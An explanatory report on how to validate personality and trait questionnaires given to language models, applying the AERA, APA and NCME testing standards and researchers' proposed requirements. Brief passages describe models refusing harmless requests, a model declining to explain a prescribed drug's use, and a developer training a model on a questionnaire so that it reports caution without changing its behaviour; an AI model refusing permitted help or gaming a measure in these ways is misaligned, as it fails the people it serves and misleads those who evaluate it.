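# Validation standards for psychometric instruments built for AI systems

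## What it means to validate a psychological test taken by an AI system

Psychometrics is the science of measuring psychological characteristics, such as personality, values and reasoning ability, with tests. Psychologists developed its methods on people. Since about 2022, researchers have also given psychological tests to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and published the results as traits, such as agreeableness or caution. Validating such a test means gathering evidence that its scores mean what the researchers take them to mean and suit their intended use.

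Validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the questionnaire itself. *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence* (Villarreal-Zegarra, Paredes-Gonzales and García-Serna, 2026) describes validity in tests of people as a claim about the interpretation and use of scores, and says that this claim needs evidence. Each interpretation needs its own evidence, because a caution score might be a good measure of how a chatbot describes itself but a poor predictor of whether it will refuse a dangerous request.

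### How a language model answers a question

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It produces an answer by choosing one token, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that whoever runs the model can place before the conversation. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) used a short system prompt to tell each model to expect a statement, assure it that no answer was right or wrong, and ask for a whole number from 1 to 5.

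Suppose a model reads a statement about caution and assigns probability 0.6 to the answer 4, 0.3 to the answer 3 and 0.1 to the answer 5. The software then has to pick one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, which here is 4. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the model will answer 4 in about six conversations out of ten. The sampling temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, while a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of the answer 4 from 60 to about 78 per cent. The seed is the number that starts the random number generator. The same seed with the same settings should reproduce the same draw, though companies that host models do not always guarantee it.

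So a single answer is one sample from a distribution. The long-run average in this example is 3.8, but no single answer can show that, and greedy decoding would give 4. Contreras put every item to every model 30 times at temperature 1.0, each time in a fresh conversation, and averaged the answers.

A model's answers can vary systematically as well as by chance. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of the field, reports that small changes in the form of a prompt or the order of the options can cause such shifts. Repeating the test does not remove them, because the wording stays the same each time. Instructions to play a role also change scores. In an experiment described in *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024), adding short personality descriptions written by GPT-4 to the prompt raised most models' scores on almost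 every trait.

"The model" is therefore an imprecise name for the test taker. Ye and colleagues find two conventions in the literature. Some researchers treat a model with its default settings as one individual, while others assign many personas to one model and treat the results as a population. "Respondent" is the neutral word for whatever a study counts as one test taker.

### From answers to a score

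An item is a single question or statement in a test. In a self-report test, respondents answer items about their own tendencies, usually on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

Two statements that Contreras wrote for models show how the scoring works. Agreeing with "I decline requests that others might consider acceptable" suggests caution, so the scorer uses the answer unchanged. The other statement says the model will "engage with uncomfortable or sensitive topics" when the user has a legitimate reason. Agreeing with it suggests less caution, so the item is reverse-keyed, which means the scorer subtracts the answer from 6 before averaging.

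A model that answers 4 to the first item and 2 to the second gets 4 and 6 − 2 = 4, which average to a caution score of 4. A model that answers 4 to both gets 4 and 6 − 4 = 2, which average to 3. The second model agreed with two opposite statements, and the reverse-keyed item prevents its habit of agreeing from being counted as caution. If the test had only the first item, both models would have scored 4.

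Caution is the construct, the trait or disposition that the test is meant to measure. It doesn't appear in either answer, so a researcher has to infer it from a pattern of answers. In people, the construct is supposed to be something in the person that produces the pattern. For models, Ye and colleagues use a weaker definition. They define a construct as systematic patterns in a model's responses and make no claim about feelings or an inner life. Under this definition, a researcher can validate a caution test for a chatbot without settling whether the chatbot has a mind.

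Personality items have no answer key, unlike mathematics benchmarks, so nobody can mark an AI system's answer of 4 as wrong. Evidence that the 4 means anything has to come from somewhere other than the answer itself.

### Why a repeatable score can still be wrong

Reliability is how far scores stay the same when things that should not matter change, such as the day, the seed or the order of the options. Validity is how far the evidence supports a stated interpretation and use of the score. Researchers express both largely through correlations. The correlation r between two sets of numbers x and y, taken from the same respondents, is

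r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. It runs from +1 (the two rise together along a straight line) through 0 (no linear relation) to −1 (one rises as the other falls).

Take four invented models, each tested for caution in two different weeks and then given the same hundred borderline requests.

| Model | Caution score, week 1 | Caution score, week 2 | Requests refused |
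|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.0 | 30 |
| B | 3.0 | 3.0 | 10 |
| C | 4.0 | 4.0 | 40 |
| D | 5.0 | 5.0 | 20 |

The caution scores from the two weeks have a correlation of exactly 1, but their correlation with refusals is exactly 0. Anyone who used this test to pick the model most likely to refuse would choose D, which refuses half as often as C. The scores separate the models perfectly in both weeks, so they measure something other than the tendency to refuse.

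In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models a 300-item human personality questionnaire. It measures the Big Five, the traits psychologists most often use to describe personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Five of the models, most of them small, gave the same number for every item, whether the statement was "I worry about things" or "I keep my cool".

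Suppose one of these models answered 4 to every item. The neuroticism scale has 33 forward-keyed items and 27 reverse-keyed items, on which a 4 counts as 2, so the model would score (33 × 4 + 27 × 2) / 60 = 3.1. On a scale with only forward-keyed items, it would score 4. Each score would be the same in every run, and the difference between them would come only from the mix of items in the questionnaire.

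A score that is mostly noise cannot measure anything well, so a test with poor reliability cannot have much validity. But good reliability does not establish validity. Contreras's five trait scores, for example, were highly stable but on average barely related to how human raters judged the same models' behaviour.

### Human, adapted and AI-native instruments

Tests given to models come in three kinds, and a finding about one kind does not automatically carry over to the others.

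The simplest approach is to give models a human test with its items unchanged. The 44-item Big Five Inventory is a common choice. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* uses it, and Contreras used it as a point of comparison. According to Ye and colleagues, most researchers who study personality in models have simply administered established inventories like this one.

An adapted instrument measures the same traits as a human test but changes the items or the format. The best-known example is the Machine Personality Inventory, which Jiang and five co-authors (2022) introduced in *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models*. *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey of such tools, traces the inventory's items to the International Personality Item Pool (a collection of personality statements) and to a 15-item version of the Big Five Inventory. The model reads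 each description, chooses one of five options from "Very Accurate" to "Very Inaccurate", and receives a score from one to five on each Big Five trait.

An AI-native instrument derives its traits from how models behave. Contreras began with tendencies documented in research on AI safety and evaluation, such as flattering the user, refusing harmless requests and adding material nobody asked for. The 300 items consisted of 240 statements to agree or disagree with and 60 short scenarios. Contreras then grouped the statements by the pattern of answers from 25 models, which produced five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

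The border between the first two kinds is blurred. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), models answered a 50-item Big Five questionnaire in English and Chinese, and could reply "N/A" where a statement had no stable counterpart in an AI system. The items were written for humans, but the "N/A" option adapts the response format to AI systems.

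When a model's scores on a human questionnaire do not match its behaviour, there are two possible explanations. The model may describe itself badly, or traits such as extraversion and neuroticism may be the wrong ones for describing how models differ. Contreras built an AI-native test to remove the second explanation, but did not claim that the new items would predict behaviour any better. Human questionnaires may also be contaminated, meaning that the items or the scoring key were in the model's training data. The items of popular inventories circulate widely on the internet, so a model may reproduce a familiar pattern of answers. Newly written items lower that risk, at least until they are published.

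### How the practice arose

The idea of testing machines with human tests is nearly as old as artificial intelligence itself. It began with tests of ability, which have right answers. Ye and colleagues trace it to a 1964 program that solved parts of intelligence tests, and to proposals in the early 2000s for a "psychometric AI" that would excel at every established test of mental ability.

Language models were the first AI systems to be given personality questionnaires. In *Estimating the Personality of White-Box Language Models* (April 2022), Karra, Nguyen and Tulabandhula prompted models with the fifty statements of a Big Five questionnaire. The models were better at continuing a text than at following instructions, so a second program converted their free-text replies into trait scores. Karra and colleagues chose self-report over ratings by others partly to avoid deciding who counts as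 a language model's peer. Jiang and co-authors followed in May with their inventory. *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models* followed in December 2022 and used Big Five statements reworded with a gap for the model to fill, as in "I am {blank} the life of the party".

In all three papers, researchers tried to change the traits as well as measure them. They put the scores to practical use from the first year, before anyone had established what the scores measured in a model.

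### What depends on the scores

One use of psychological tests is to compare models. *Evaluating Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Bhandari, Naseem and colleagues, 2025) reports distinct personality profiles even among models of the same family, and Karra and colleagues suggested that a model with a friendly personality might suit customer service. Such advice depends on a valid score, but Meyer and colleagues found that a model's apparent profile shifts with the items in the test, so much that a tester could manufacture a profile by selecting items.

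Developers and researchers also use trait scores to steer models. Ye and colleagues describe three methods: prompts that describe a personality, changes to a model's internal activations while it generates text, and further training. For all three, a questionnaire often supplies the target or the measure of success. If the questionnaire mostly measures a habit of agreeing, the steering may change that habit without changing the trait, and the score will still indicate success.

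Claims about safety and governance have more serious consequences but thinner support. Ye and colleagues cite research in which personality scores correlate with model safety, including a finding that better-aligned models score higher on "Sensing" and "Judging". Both are scales of the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, which they describe as lacking robust validity even for people. Contreras released the AI-native instrument for research and rules out using it to certify a model's safety or to select a model. A regulator or company that wants to say a model is cautious would need evidence for that specific claim.

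### The checks, in order

For tests of people, Villarreal-Zegarra and colleagues organise the evidence into stages that a test must pass in order, from defining the construct to documenting the finished measure. The professional standards for educational and psychological testing list five sources of validity evidence. A test taken by a model needs a similar sequence, with additions for prompts, random sampling and changing model versions. Following the order saves work, because there is little point in comparing a score with behaviour if the score changes when someone reverses the answer options.

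1. State the claim. Name the construct, the respondent (model version, system prompt, temperature, any persona) and the decision that the score is supposed to inform.
2. Write or choose items that cover the whole construct, include enough reverse-keyed ones, and consider whether the model has met them in training.
3. Measure reliability across repeated runs and seeds, and also across prompt variants, which are changes of wording, order or format that leave the meaning of the question alone.
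4. Check the structure of the answers. Items for one trait should move together because of what they ask, and not because the model favours one end of the scale.
5. Compare methods. A questionnaire and a scenario test of caution should agree with each other more than either agrees with a test of, say, verbosity.
6. Test the scores against behaviour, recorded separately from the questionnaire and relevant to the claim in step 1.
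7. Choose norms, the scores of a reference population. A caution score of 3.8 is neither high nor low until someone says compared with whom, and a comparison with people requires evidence that the test relates to the trait in the same way in both groups.
8. Report all of it, including the exact prompts, settings and dates and the checks that the test failed. A new version of a model is a new respondent, and readers need these details to judge whether the old evidence still applies.

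## Applying the AERA, APA and NCME testing standards to a language model

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* set out how professionals should build, judge and use tests of people. Three US organisations issue them jointly: the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), the American Psychological Association (APA) and the American Educational Research Association (AERA). NCME's *Testing Standards* calls them the gold standard in the United States and worldwide, though NCME is judging its own publication. According to AERA's briefing slides, *Standards for Education and Psychological Testing*, the Standards did not originate in any law or court ruling, but the US Supreme Court, lower courts and nearly all state school-testing programmes have cited them.

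The current edition of the standards dates from 2014. In *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*, Zahner, Steedle and colleagues (2025) count 240 standards on its 230 pages, compared with 148 on 40 pages in the first joint edition of 1966. The 2014 edition opens with three foundations chapters, on validity, reliability and fairness. Doğan (2016) points out in a presentation, *The future is here*, that its treatment of reliability stresses how precise a score is at each level more than a single overall figure. Fairness first got its own foundations chapter in this edition, when the revisers merged material from several chapters.

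### Validating an interpretation for a use

*Validity*, the first chapter, defines validity in terms of both the interpretation and the use of scores. It calls the phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect because no test supports every interpretation in every situation. For example, evidence that a mathematics test places students in the right course doesn't show that a school can use the test to evaluate teachers.

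Some theorists object to this definition because they think that what a score means and whether anyone should act on it are separate questions, and that one term can't cover both. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, defends the definition as real progress after a century of disagreement because it combines interpretation and use in one idea. The joint definition is practical for language models because people often want a caution score in order to choose a model or show that training worked. The critics' distinction still helps sort assumptions into those about what the score means and those about whether acting on it is wise.

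The Standards are written for human test takers. Under Standard 1.1, developers should state which population a test is for, and for the established personality questionnaires that population is human. Under Standard 1.4, anyone who interprets scores in a way that has not been validated must justify the new interpretation and, if necessary, collect new evidence. This applies to a researcher who gives a human questionnaire to a chatbot, however much evidence exists for its use with people. Adapting the items doesn't remove the duty, because the comment on Standard 1.4 calls for separate evidence whenever a change to the test alters the construct.

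### The revision under way

The 2014 edition of the standards is still the newest on the official site (AERA, APA and NCME, *Open Access files*), but a committee is rewriting it. AERA announced the committee's co-chairs in February 2024 (*Co-Chairs of the Joint Committee Leading the Revision of the Standards*, 2024) and its members in June (*Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards*, 2024). In April 2026 the committee took its proposals to association members. NCME's *2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) lists a joint session on the foundations chapters for 10 April. AERA said that another session, on how organisations develop, administer and score tests, would describe the major proposed changes and give members time to respond. A final text may not appear soon, since the previous committee first met in January 2009, by Doğan's account, and its edition appeared in 2014.

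Discussions of the new edition of the *Standards* treat AI mostly as a tool for testing people. When NCME surveyed its members in early 2023, 24 comments asked for the new edition to cover AI, machine learning and automation. Zahner and colleagues report that respondents meant uses such as writing items, supervising online exams and scoring essays. Only 69 of about 1,700 members gave usable answers, so the survey is a poor guide to the views of the whole membership. A session described in NCME's *Aligning AI with Assessment Standards* also focused on a use of this kind, generating reading passages for a national school assessment. The new edition may offer little guidance on models that take tests themselves.

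The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted guidance on a related subject, automated benchmarks of language models. In the draft, NIST asks evaluators to start by documenting what they want to measure and how they will use the results (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). But NIST considers such benchmarks best suited to tasks with verifiable answers, which personality items don't have. Researchers, not professional bodies, have written the standards specific to psychological tests of models, such as Lin's framework and a list of seven requirements.

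### Taking one claim apart

Suppose a company that supplies software to hospitals reads a table of trait scores and concludes that model A is more cautious than model B, so A should be used for medical advice. *Validity* recommends breaking such an interpretation into propositions and finding evidence for each. Its example is a mathematics test that decides who may enter an advanced course. The propositions include that the course requires the skills in the test, that writing ability doesn't unduly affect the scores, and that high scorers do better in the course. The company's conclusion about A and B depends on at least seven such propositions.

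| Assumption | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| The items cover the kind of caution that matters in medicine | They ask about controversial opinions and never about doses or urgent symptoms |
| A's answers reflect caution | A favours high numbers on any scale |
| The gap between A and B would survive a repeat of the test | With the answer options reversed, B comes out ahead |
| A given score means the same thing in both models | B misreads the answer format and often picks the middle option |
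| Models with higher scores handle medical questions more cautiously | A describes itself as careful and recommends doses without asking about allergies |
| The model that took the test is the one patients will talk to | The hospital adds a system prompt that asks for short, decisive answers |
| More caution makes for better advice | A won't explain how to take a prescribed drug, and the patient guesses |

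A caution test that never mentions doses misses important parts of the trait, a problem the Standards call construct underrepresentation. A model's tendency to choose high numbers adds construct-irrelevant variance, the Standards' term for variation in scores that comes from something other than the trait.

Strong evidence for one assumption doesn't reduce the need for evidence on the rest. The last assumption is easy to overlook. *Validity* describes a similar case, in which a school district tests children's readiness for kindergarten and keeps out those with low scores. The scores may predict kindergarten performance well, but the district needs different evidence to claim that the policy benefits children most. The children it turned away might have gained the most from attending. Similarly, A could be the more cautious model and B could still do patients more good.

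Choosing A over B is also a classification. For classifications, Standard 2.16, which Doğan quotes, calls for an estimate of the percentage of test takers who would be placed in the same category on two replications. The supplier would need to know how often a new administration, with new seeds and equivalent wordings, would again lead it to choose A.

A test's developer and its user share responsibility for the evidence. A supplier who used Contreras's AI-native instrument to choose a model, against Contreras's advice, would have to provide the evidence for that use. That evidence would have to be strong, since the Standards allow for stricter demands when more is at stake.

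Five sources of evidence can bear on these assumptions. *Validity* states that they are not five types of validity and that no interpretation automatically needs all of them.

### Test content

Developers of a human test describe the domain in detail and ask experts whether the items represent it. For a licensing exam, people in the occupation might sort the items by the part of the job each covers. Under Standard 1.9, the developers should report the experts' qualifications and instructions, whether they worked independently, and how closely they agreed.

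This procedure transfers well to language models. The developer of a test of medical caution could sample real conversations, list the situations that call for care (drug interactions, urgent symptoms, requests for more certainty than any doctor could give) and have clinicians check the test items against the list. Clinicians may not know how chatbots tend to fail, so the panel should include people who study models.

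Items written for people transfer less well, because they draw on life experience that a chatbot doesn't have. A person who agrees with "I worry about things" can be thinking of particular nights when they worried. The Standards also count wording, format and sometimes administration as part of a test's content. For a model, that includes the system prompt and the instruction on how to answer, so a researcher who changes either has changed the test.

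Developers of a human test can check for the effects of coaching by comparing people who were coached with people who weren't. Outsiders can seldom tell whether a language model has had the equivalent of coaching, because they can't search its training data for the test items. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, worked around this by having GPT-5 rephrase the items of three human tests and then correcting the results by hand. The models may well still recognise the ideas, even though they can't have memorised the new sentences.

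### Response processes

Some interpretations of test scores depend on how the test taker reaches an answer. If a test is meant to measure mathematical reasoning, someone has to check that people are reasoning and not applying a memorised recipe. Researchers gather evidence about the process by asking test takers about their strategies, keeping drafts of their essays, or recording eye movements and response times. Standard 1.12 calls for such evidence only when the interpretation relies on a claim about the process. "Model A weighs the risk to the patient before it answers" therefore needs it, while "Model A declines more medical requests than model B" does not, because it describes only what the models do. If model A is called "cautious" because it declines more requests, a reader can easily assume that it weighs the risk.

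A chatbot asked why it answered 4 on a test item will usually give a fluent reason, perhaps that it values safety and tries not to overstate what it knows. It generates this reason after the answer, with the 4 already in its input. If the random draw had produced a 3, the model could have generated an equally fluent reason for the 3. Its values can't explain why it answered 4 rather than 3 in that conversation, because the random draw determined that.

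Mercer, Martin and Swatton (2026) argue more generally, in *Applying psychometrics to large language model simulated populations*, that psychometric tests assume a stable identity and a capacity for introspection, neither of which truly applies to language models. People also misjudge their own reasons, so interviews with human test takers are imperfect evidence too. A model's explanations may sometimes be correct, but a researcher has to check them against something else before treating them as evidence of how it produced its answers.

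When a model is asked for its reasons before its answer, it generates the answer partly from the text of those reasons. That text may still omit other influences on the answer. For example, a model could write two sensible sentences about patient safety and then pick an option because of its place in the list. Asking for reasons can also change the scores. Mercer and colleagues required an explanation with every rating, hoping for more accurate ratings, and such a requirement becomes part of the test's format.

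Experiments are better evidence of how a model reaches its answers than the model's own explanations. Jung and colleagues reversed the answer scale so that it ran from "5: strongly agree" down to "1: strongly disagree". A model that habitually picks the second option would answer 2 in the original order and 4 in the reversed one. Across 17 models, answers stayed consistent under small changes of wording and punctuation but became considerably less consistent when the order changed, and Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B were particularly inconsistent. The position of an option probably influenced their answers, whatever reasons they might have given. Researchers can also delete a step from a model's written reasoning to see whether the answer changes. If they have the model's weights, they can alter its internal activations, which has no equivalent for a person filling in a form.

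Other kinds of process evidence lose their meaning for a language model. A person's response time can be a sign of hesitation, but a chatbot's depends largely on output length and server load. Researchers can sometimes read the probability a model gave to each option, which no human test provides. But Jung and colleagues scored the written answers instead, citing research that found them more reliable than first-token probabilities.

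The same demands apply to whoever does the scoring. A marker who gives higher scores for neat handwriting isn't applying the criteria. Jung and colleagues used GPT-4o as an LLM judge (a language model that rates other models' output) to decide whether a model's advice upheld values such as care or respect for authority. Anyone who relies on such a judge should test whether irrelevant features, such as the length of the advice, affect its ratings. Asking the judge to justify a rating raises the problem described above.

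### Internal structure

If caution is a single trait, respondents who score high on one caution item should tend to score high on the others. Factor analysis, a method for explaining many correlations with a few dimensions, should then yield one main dimension for those items. The calculation runs on any table of numbers, including chatbots' scores.

The structure a test shows in people may not hold for language models. Jung and colleagues cite two studies of personality tests in which the dimensions behind models' answers seemed arbitrary and didn't match the human ones. In their own evaluation, Jung and colleagues left out factor analysis and Cronbach's alpha, a common index of how closely the items of a scale are related. Both need a proper sample of individuals, and they considered it unclear how to draw one from language models. Other researchers compute these statistics anyway, and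 what the results mean depends on what they counted as a respondent.

### Relations to other variables

Test scores should relate to other measures as the theory predicts. Those measures may be other tests or a criterion, which is an outcome the researcher measures separately from the test. Researchers can collect criterion data from a model quickly, for example by asking it a thousand medical questions in an afternoon, whereas an employer may wait a year to see how new staff perform. Under Standard 1.17, the criterion must also be a good measure. A count of refusals would be a poor criterion for medical caution, because careful advice is often an answer with a warning.

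Jung and colleagues gave language models human tests of sexism, racism and morality, then compared the scores with one another and with the models' behaviour in tasks such as writing reference letters and recommending neighbourhoods. The tests related to one another roughly as theory predicts, but the scores did not match the behaviour. For sexism and racism, the correlations with behaviour were negative. Agreement between questionnaires therefore cannot replace a comparison with behaviour.

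Even if caution scores and careful medical answers correlate at 0.7 across many models, the hospital supplier can't tell from that correlation how often a model with a score of 3.8 gives dangerous advice. Under Standard 1.18, anyone who claims that a score predicts adequate performance should report the level of performance that goes with a given score. The comment on the standard recommends regression equations, which turn a score into a predicted outcome.

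Generalising from past research is harder when the test takers are models. Reviews of employment tests have found that, in some fields, much of the variation in results between workplaces comes from small samples and unreliable measures, so an employer can sometimes rely on evidence from elsewhere. *Validity* limits this to cases with a large body of comparable studies. Few such studies exist for models, and each release brings a new kind of test taker, so the supplier needs evidence on A and B themselves.

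### Consequences of testing

Not every bad outcome counts against the interpretation of a score. *Validity* discusses an employment test that leads to different hiring rates for different groups. If the groups differ in skills the job requires, the interpretation still holds, and how to respond to the different rates is a policy question for the employer. If the test requires advanced reading skills for a job that involves little reading, the different rates suggest a fault in the test.

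Suppose the hospital chooses A, and patients stop using it because its answers are vague. If the test counted vagueness as caution, the complaints show that the score is flawed. But if A really is cautious and patients find caution unhelpful, the score may be right, and choosing A may have been the mistake.

In human testing, many of the consequences fall on the person who took the test, and the Standards devote a chapter to the rights of test takers. When a test is used to choose a medical chatbot, the consequences fall on patients, who may not know that the test influenced the choice. Teaching to the test can also go much further with AI. School testing can lead teachers to neglect subjects that the test leaves out, but an AI developer can train a model on the questionnaire itself until the model reliably describes itself as cautious. Its medical answers might not change at all. The temptation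 to do this grows as buyers rely more on the score.

### Who is the respondent?

Under Standard 1.8, researchers should describe the people in a validation sample in as much detail as is practical. To apply this to language models, they first have to decide what counts as a member of the sample, and three conventions for doing so are in use.

| Respondent | Where differences in scores come from | Question the scores can answer |
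|---|---|---|
| One model version with fixed settings | Training, size and settings | Do models with higher scores behave differently? |
| One run of one model | Random choice of tokens | How precisely do we know this model's average? |
| One persona assigned to a model | The description of the character | How consistently does the model play different characters? |

Jung and colleagues treated each model as an individual, ran it five times with different seeds and compared the 17 models with one another. This fits how people talk about models and choose between them. The drawback is that the sample is small and many of the models are closely related. Four are sizes of Gemma 3, four are sizes of Qwen 2.5, and eleven of the 17 come from Google or Alibaba. Models that share training data and methods may also behave similarly, so these 17 may provide less information than 17 unrelated models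 would.

Repeated runs look like a cheap way to enlarge the sample. Contreras put each item to 25 models 30 times, which amounts to 750 sets of answers. But 30 sets from one model are 30 measurements of the same respondent, just as weighing one person 30 times doesn't produce 30 people. A standard formula shows how much the repetition is worth when the goal is to learn about models in general. With k models and n runs of each,

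effective number of respondents = kn / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between models. If the runs of a model agreed no better than runs of different models, ρ would be 0 and the effective number would be 750. If every run of a model gave the same score, ρ would be 1 and the effective number would be 25. Suppose that the models' average scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 and that runs of one model vary around its average with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then ρ = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.01) = 0.96, and the 750 sets of answers are worth about 26 independent respondents.

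Treating respondents as independent when they are not can make an imprecise result look precise. Suppose caution scores and refusals have a correlation of 0.2. With 750 independent respondents, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.13 to 0.27, clearly above zero. With 25, it would run from about −0.21 to 0.55, which is compatible with no relation. The Standards include a similar warning about expert judges in the comment on Standard 1.9, which allows judges to confer and reach a consensus, but not to count their judgements as statistically independent afterwards.

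Running each model more times doesn't show how traits correlate. Contreras gave every item in a fresh conversation, so the seventh run of one item and the seventh run of another share only the model, and random variation in one answer doesn't affect the other. Any real correlation between items in the pooled data has to come from differences among the 25 models.

Repeated runs are still useful for a claim about two particular models. In the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 for the answers 3, 4 and 5, single answers have a standard deviation of 0.6, so the standard error of the average is 0.27 for five runs and 0.11 for 30. That might be enough to show that A's average answer to this item is higher than B's. The result would hold only for that wording of that item, and it would not show whether high scorers in general behave cautiously.

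Mercer and colleagues had GPT-4 write 310 personas, which were short biographies with occupations matched to the census for England and Wales, and then rate itself as each persona on 1,710 adjectives. The design followed a 2004 study of 310 people that underlies HEXACO, a six-trait model of personality. GPT-4's ratings partly reproduced the human structure. In the six-factor solution, three factors had very high internal consistency and resembled the opposite ends of honesty-humility, extraversion and agreeableness. The other three had negative values of Cronbach's alpha, so their adjectives did not form coherent scales.

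The same model plays every respondent, so all the differences between them start from the biographies. If a careful accountant character scores higher on conscientiousness than an impulsive musician, GPT-4 has followed the descriptions, and the gap doesn't measure how conscientious GPT-4 is without a role. Results from other models fit this reading. Mercer and colleagues compared the factors from the adjectives with the characters' scores on a 100-item HEXACO questionnaire. The average absolute correlation was 0.77 for GPT-4, 0.75 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.71 for Phi-4, but only 0.22 for Llama 3.2. Every model played the same characters, so the drop most likely reflects how well Llama 3.2 kept to its roles.

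The choice of personas affects the results too. Mercer and colleagues cite an experiment with 2,000 personas in which a second set of personas changed the correlations between traits. Jung and colleagues raise the same doubt about a persona study of 18 models that reported good reliability and validity for eight of them. Personas are the right respondents when the claim concerns role-play, such as whether simulated people can stand in for survey participants, the question Mercer and colleagues studied. For the claim about medical advice, the respondent is the model version with the system prompt and settings that the hospital will use. Runs are repeated measurements of that respondent, and a persona belongs in the test only if patients will encounter it.

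### Fairness between models

*Educational Measurement* (2026), a handbook of the field, lists four views of fairness in the Standards: equitable treatment of test takers, access to the construct, absence of measurement bias, and valid interpretation and use of scores. These views are relevant to models even if a chatbot can't suffer an injustice, because a test that measures one model less well than another produces a misleading comparison, which harms users.

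Under Standard 3.2, as Doğan quotes it, developers should limit the influence of characteristics unrelated to the construct, including linguistic ones. A model with weak Swahili may get a low caution score in Swahili because it misread the items. But if the hospital's patients write in Swahili, the supplier needs to know how cautious the model is in that language. Under Standard 3.3, developers should include the relevant subgroups in their studies, and for a chatbot these would include the languages its users speak.

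Different formats suit different model families. When testing Centaur, a model trained on data from psychological experiments, Jung and colleagues enclosed each answer option in special marks, as the model's developers recommend. In human testing this would be an accommodation, a change that removes an obstacle without altering what the test measures. Researchers can also check for differential item functioning, which occurs when respondents from two groups have the same overall level of a trait but answer one item differently. This check needs many respondents in each group, so a family of four models is far too small.

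Models sometimes refuse to answer sensitive items, and Jung and colleagues added strict instructions to prevent this. But on a test of caution, refusing may be a sign of caution, so a researcher who treats refusals as missing data could discard the strongest evidence about the most cautious models.

Some models are also harder to access than others. Mercer and colleagues used GPT-4 through Microsoft's Azure service and had to drop one adjective because the service's content filter withheld the answers of 225 of the 310 characters. With open weights, a researcher can keep a fixed version of a model, control the seed and repeat the test years later, whereas a hosted model may change or disappear. A similar conflict arose over automated essay scoring during the revision that produced the 2014 edition. As NCME describes it, companies used proprietary algorithms that test users needed to evaluate.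 If model A has open weights and model B is available only through its developer's service, the supplier may be able to check the evidence for A but have to take the evidence for B on trust.

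## Standards researchers have proposed for testing models

The 2014 Standards give no direct guidance on problems peculiar to language models, such as a test that appears in the training data or an answer that changes with the order of the options. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have tried to provide that guidance. Some list conditions that a test must meet or set out a procedure for building one. Others argue against starting from human tests.

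### Seven requirements

In *Is Machine Psychology here?*, Löhn, Kiehne and colleagues (2024) adapted seven requirements from the 2014 Standards and the International Test Commission's guidelines on using tests. They dropped rules that make no sense for a machine, such as those on the test taker's privacy. They consider all seven requirements necessary but don't claim that the list is complete.

1. Reliability for the intended use. Scores should hold steady when someone repeats the test, and researchers must show this for each population. Greedy decoding can make a model answer identically every time, but it reveals only a small part of the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore also need reworded versions of the test, or a comparison of items that measure the same thing.
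2. Validity for the intended use. Theory and evidence must support the interpretation of the score, because otherwise nobody knows what the test measures. Löhn and colleagues call this the most important requirement. They list four of the Standards' five sources of evidence and leave out the consequences of testing.
3. Suitability for the test taker. The format must fit what the model can read and produce. Some tests of whether children understand other people's beliefs use dolls and objects, for example. A researcher who turns one into a written story has changed the test and needs new evidence for it.
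4. Non-disclosure of the test. The training data should not contain the items, because models can reproduce patterns from it. Researchers must show that exposure has no effect or use material the model hasn't met.
5. Validity for every model. A gap between models A and B means little if the test works only for A.
6. Validity of translations. A model may know a language well and still face a translated item that no longer asks the same thing.
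7. Transparent use. Researchers should disclose the whole set-up, including the model's weights, the formats and the generation settings. Each can change the scores, and other researchers can't compare results without them.

These requirements can conflict. Rewording a published item makes it less likely that the model has seen it, but the evidence for the old wording doesn't automatically apply to the new one. Löhn and colleagues found one study that tested this by comparing a model's answers to original and rephrased anxiety items. The answers were significantly correlated, and the final score did not differ significantly.

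Rewording may also leave much of the contamination in place. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o reproduced key information from items in the 44-question Big Five Inventory only 36 per cent of the time, but it matched every item to its trait and converted answer options to scores without error. Some of this may be ordinary understanding, since it is easy to guess that a statement about being talkative concerns extraversion. Either way, a model that recognises the trait behind a reworded item can still give the answer that suits a desired profile.

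Löhn and colleagues specify what kinds of evidence are needed, but not how much. When they rated 25 studies on seven requirements, they gave the top mark for any supporting evidence, so a single favourable comparison of two wordings would be enough for reliability. Even so, no study earned the top mark on all seven.

### Controls from experimental psychology

Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Psychology*, put more trust in experiments than in self-report. An experimenter predicts how a model with a given construct will behave differently from a model without it, then adds controls to rule out other explanations. Hagendorff and colleagues still see some value in questionnaires, but would treat a score as a property of a model under a particular system prompt, not of the model in general.

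Some researchers recommend procedurally generated tests to protect against contamination. For example, a program could take a template about a patient who wants to combine two medicines and vary the drugs, ages and symptoms to produce hundreds of new items. They also recommend several versions of each task, so that a result doesn't depend on one wording.

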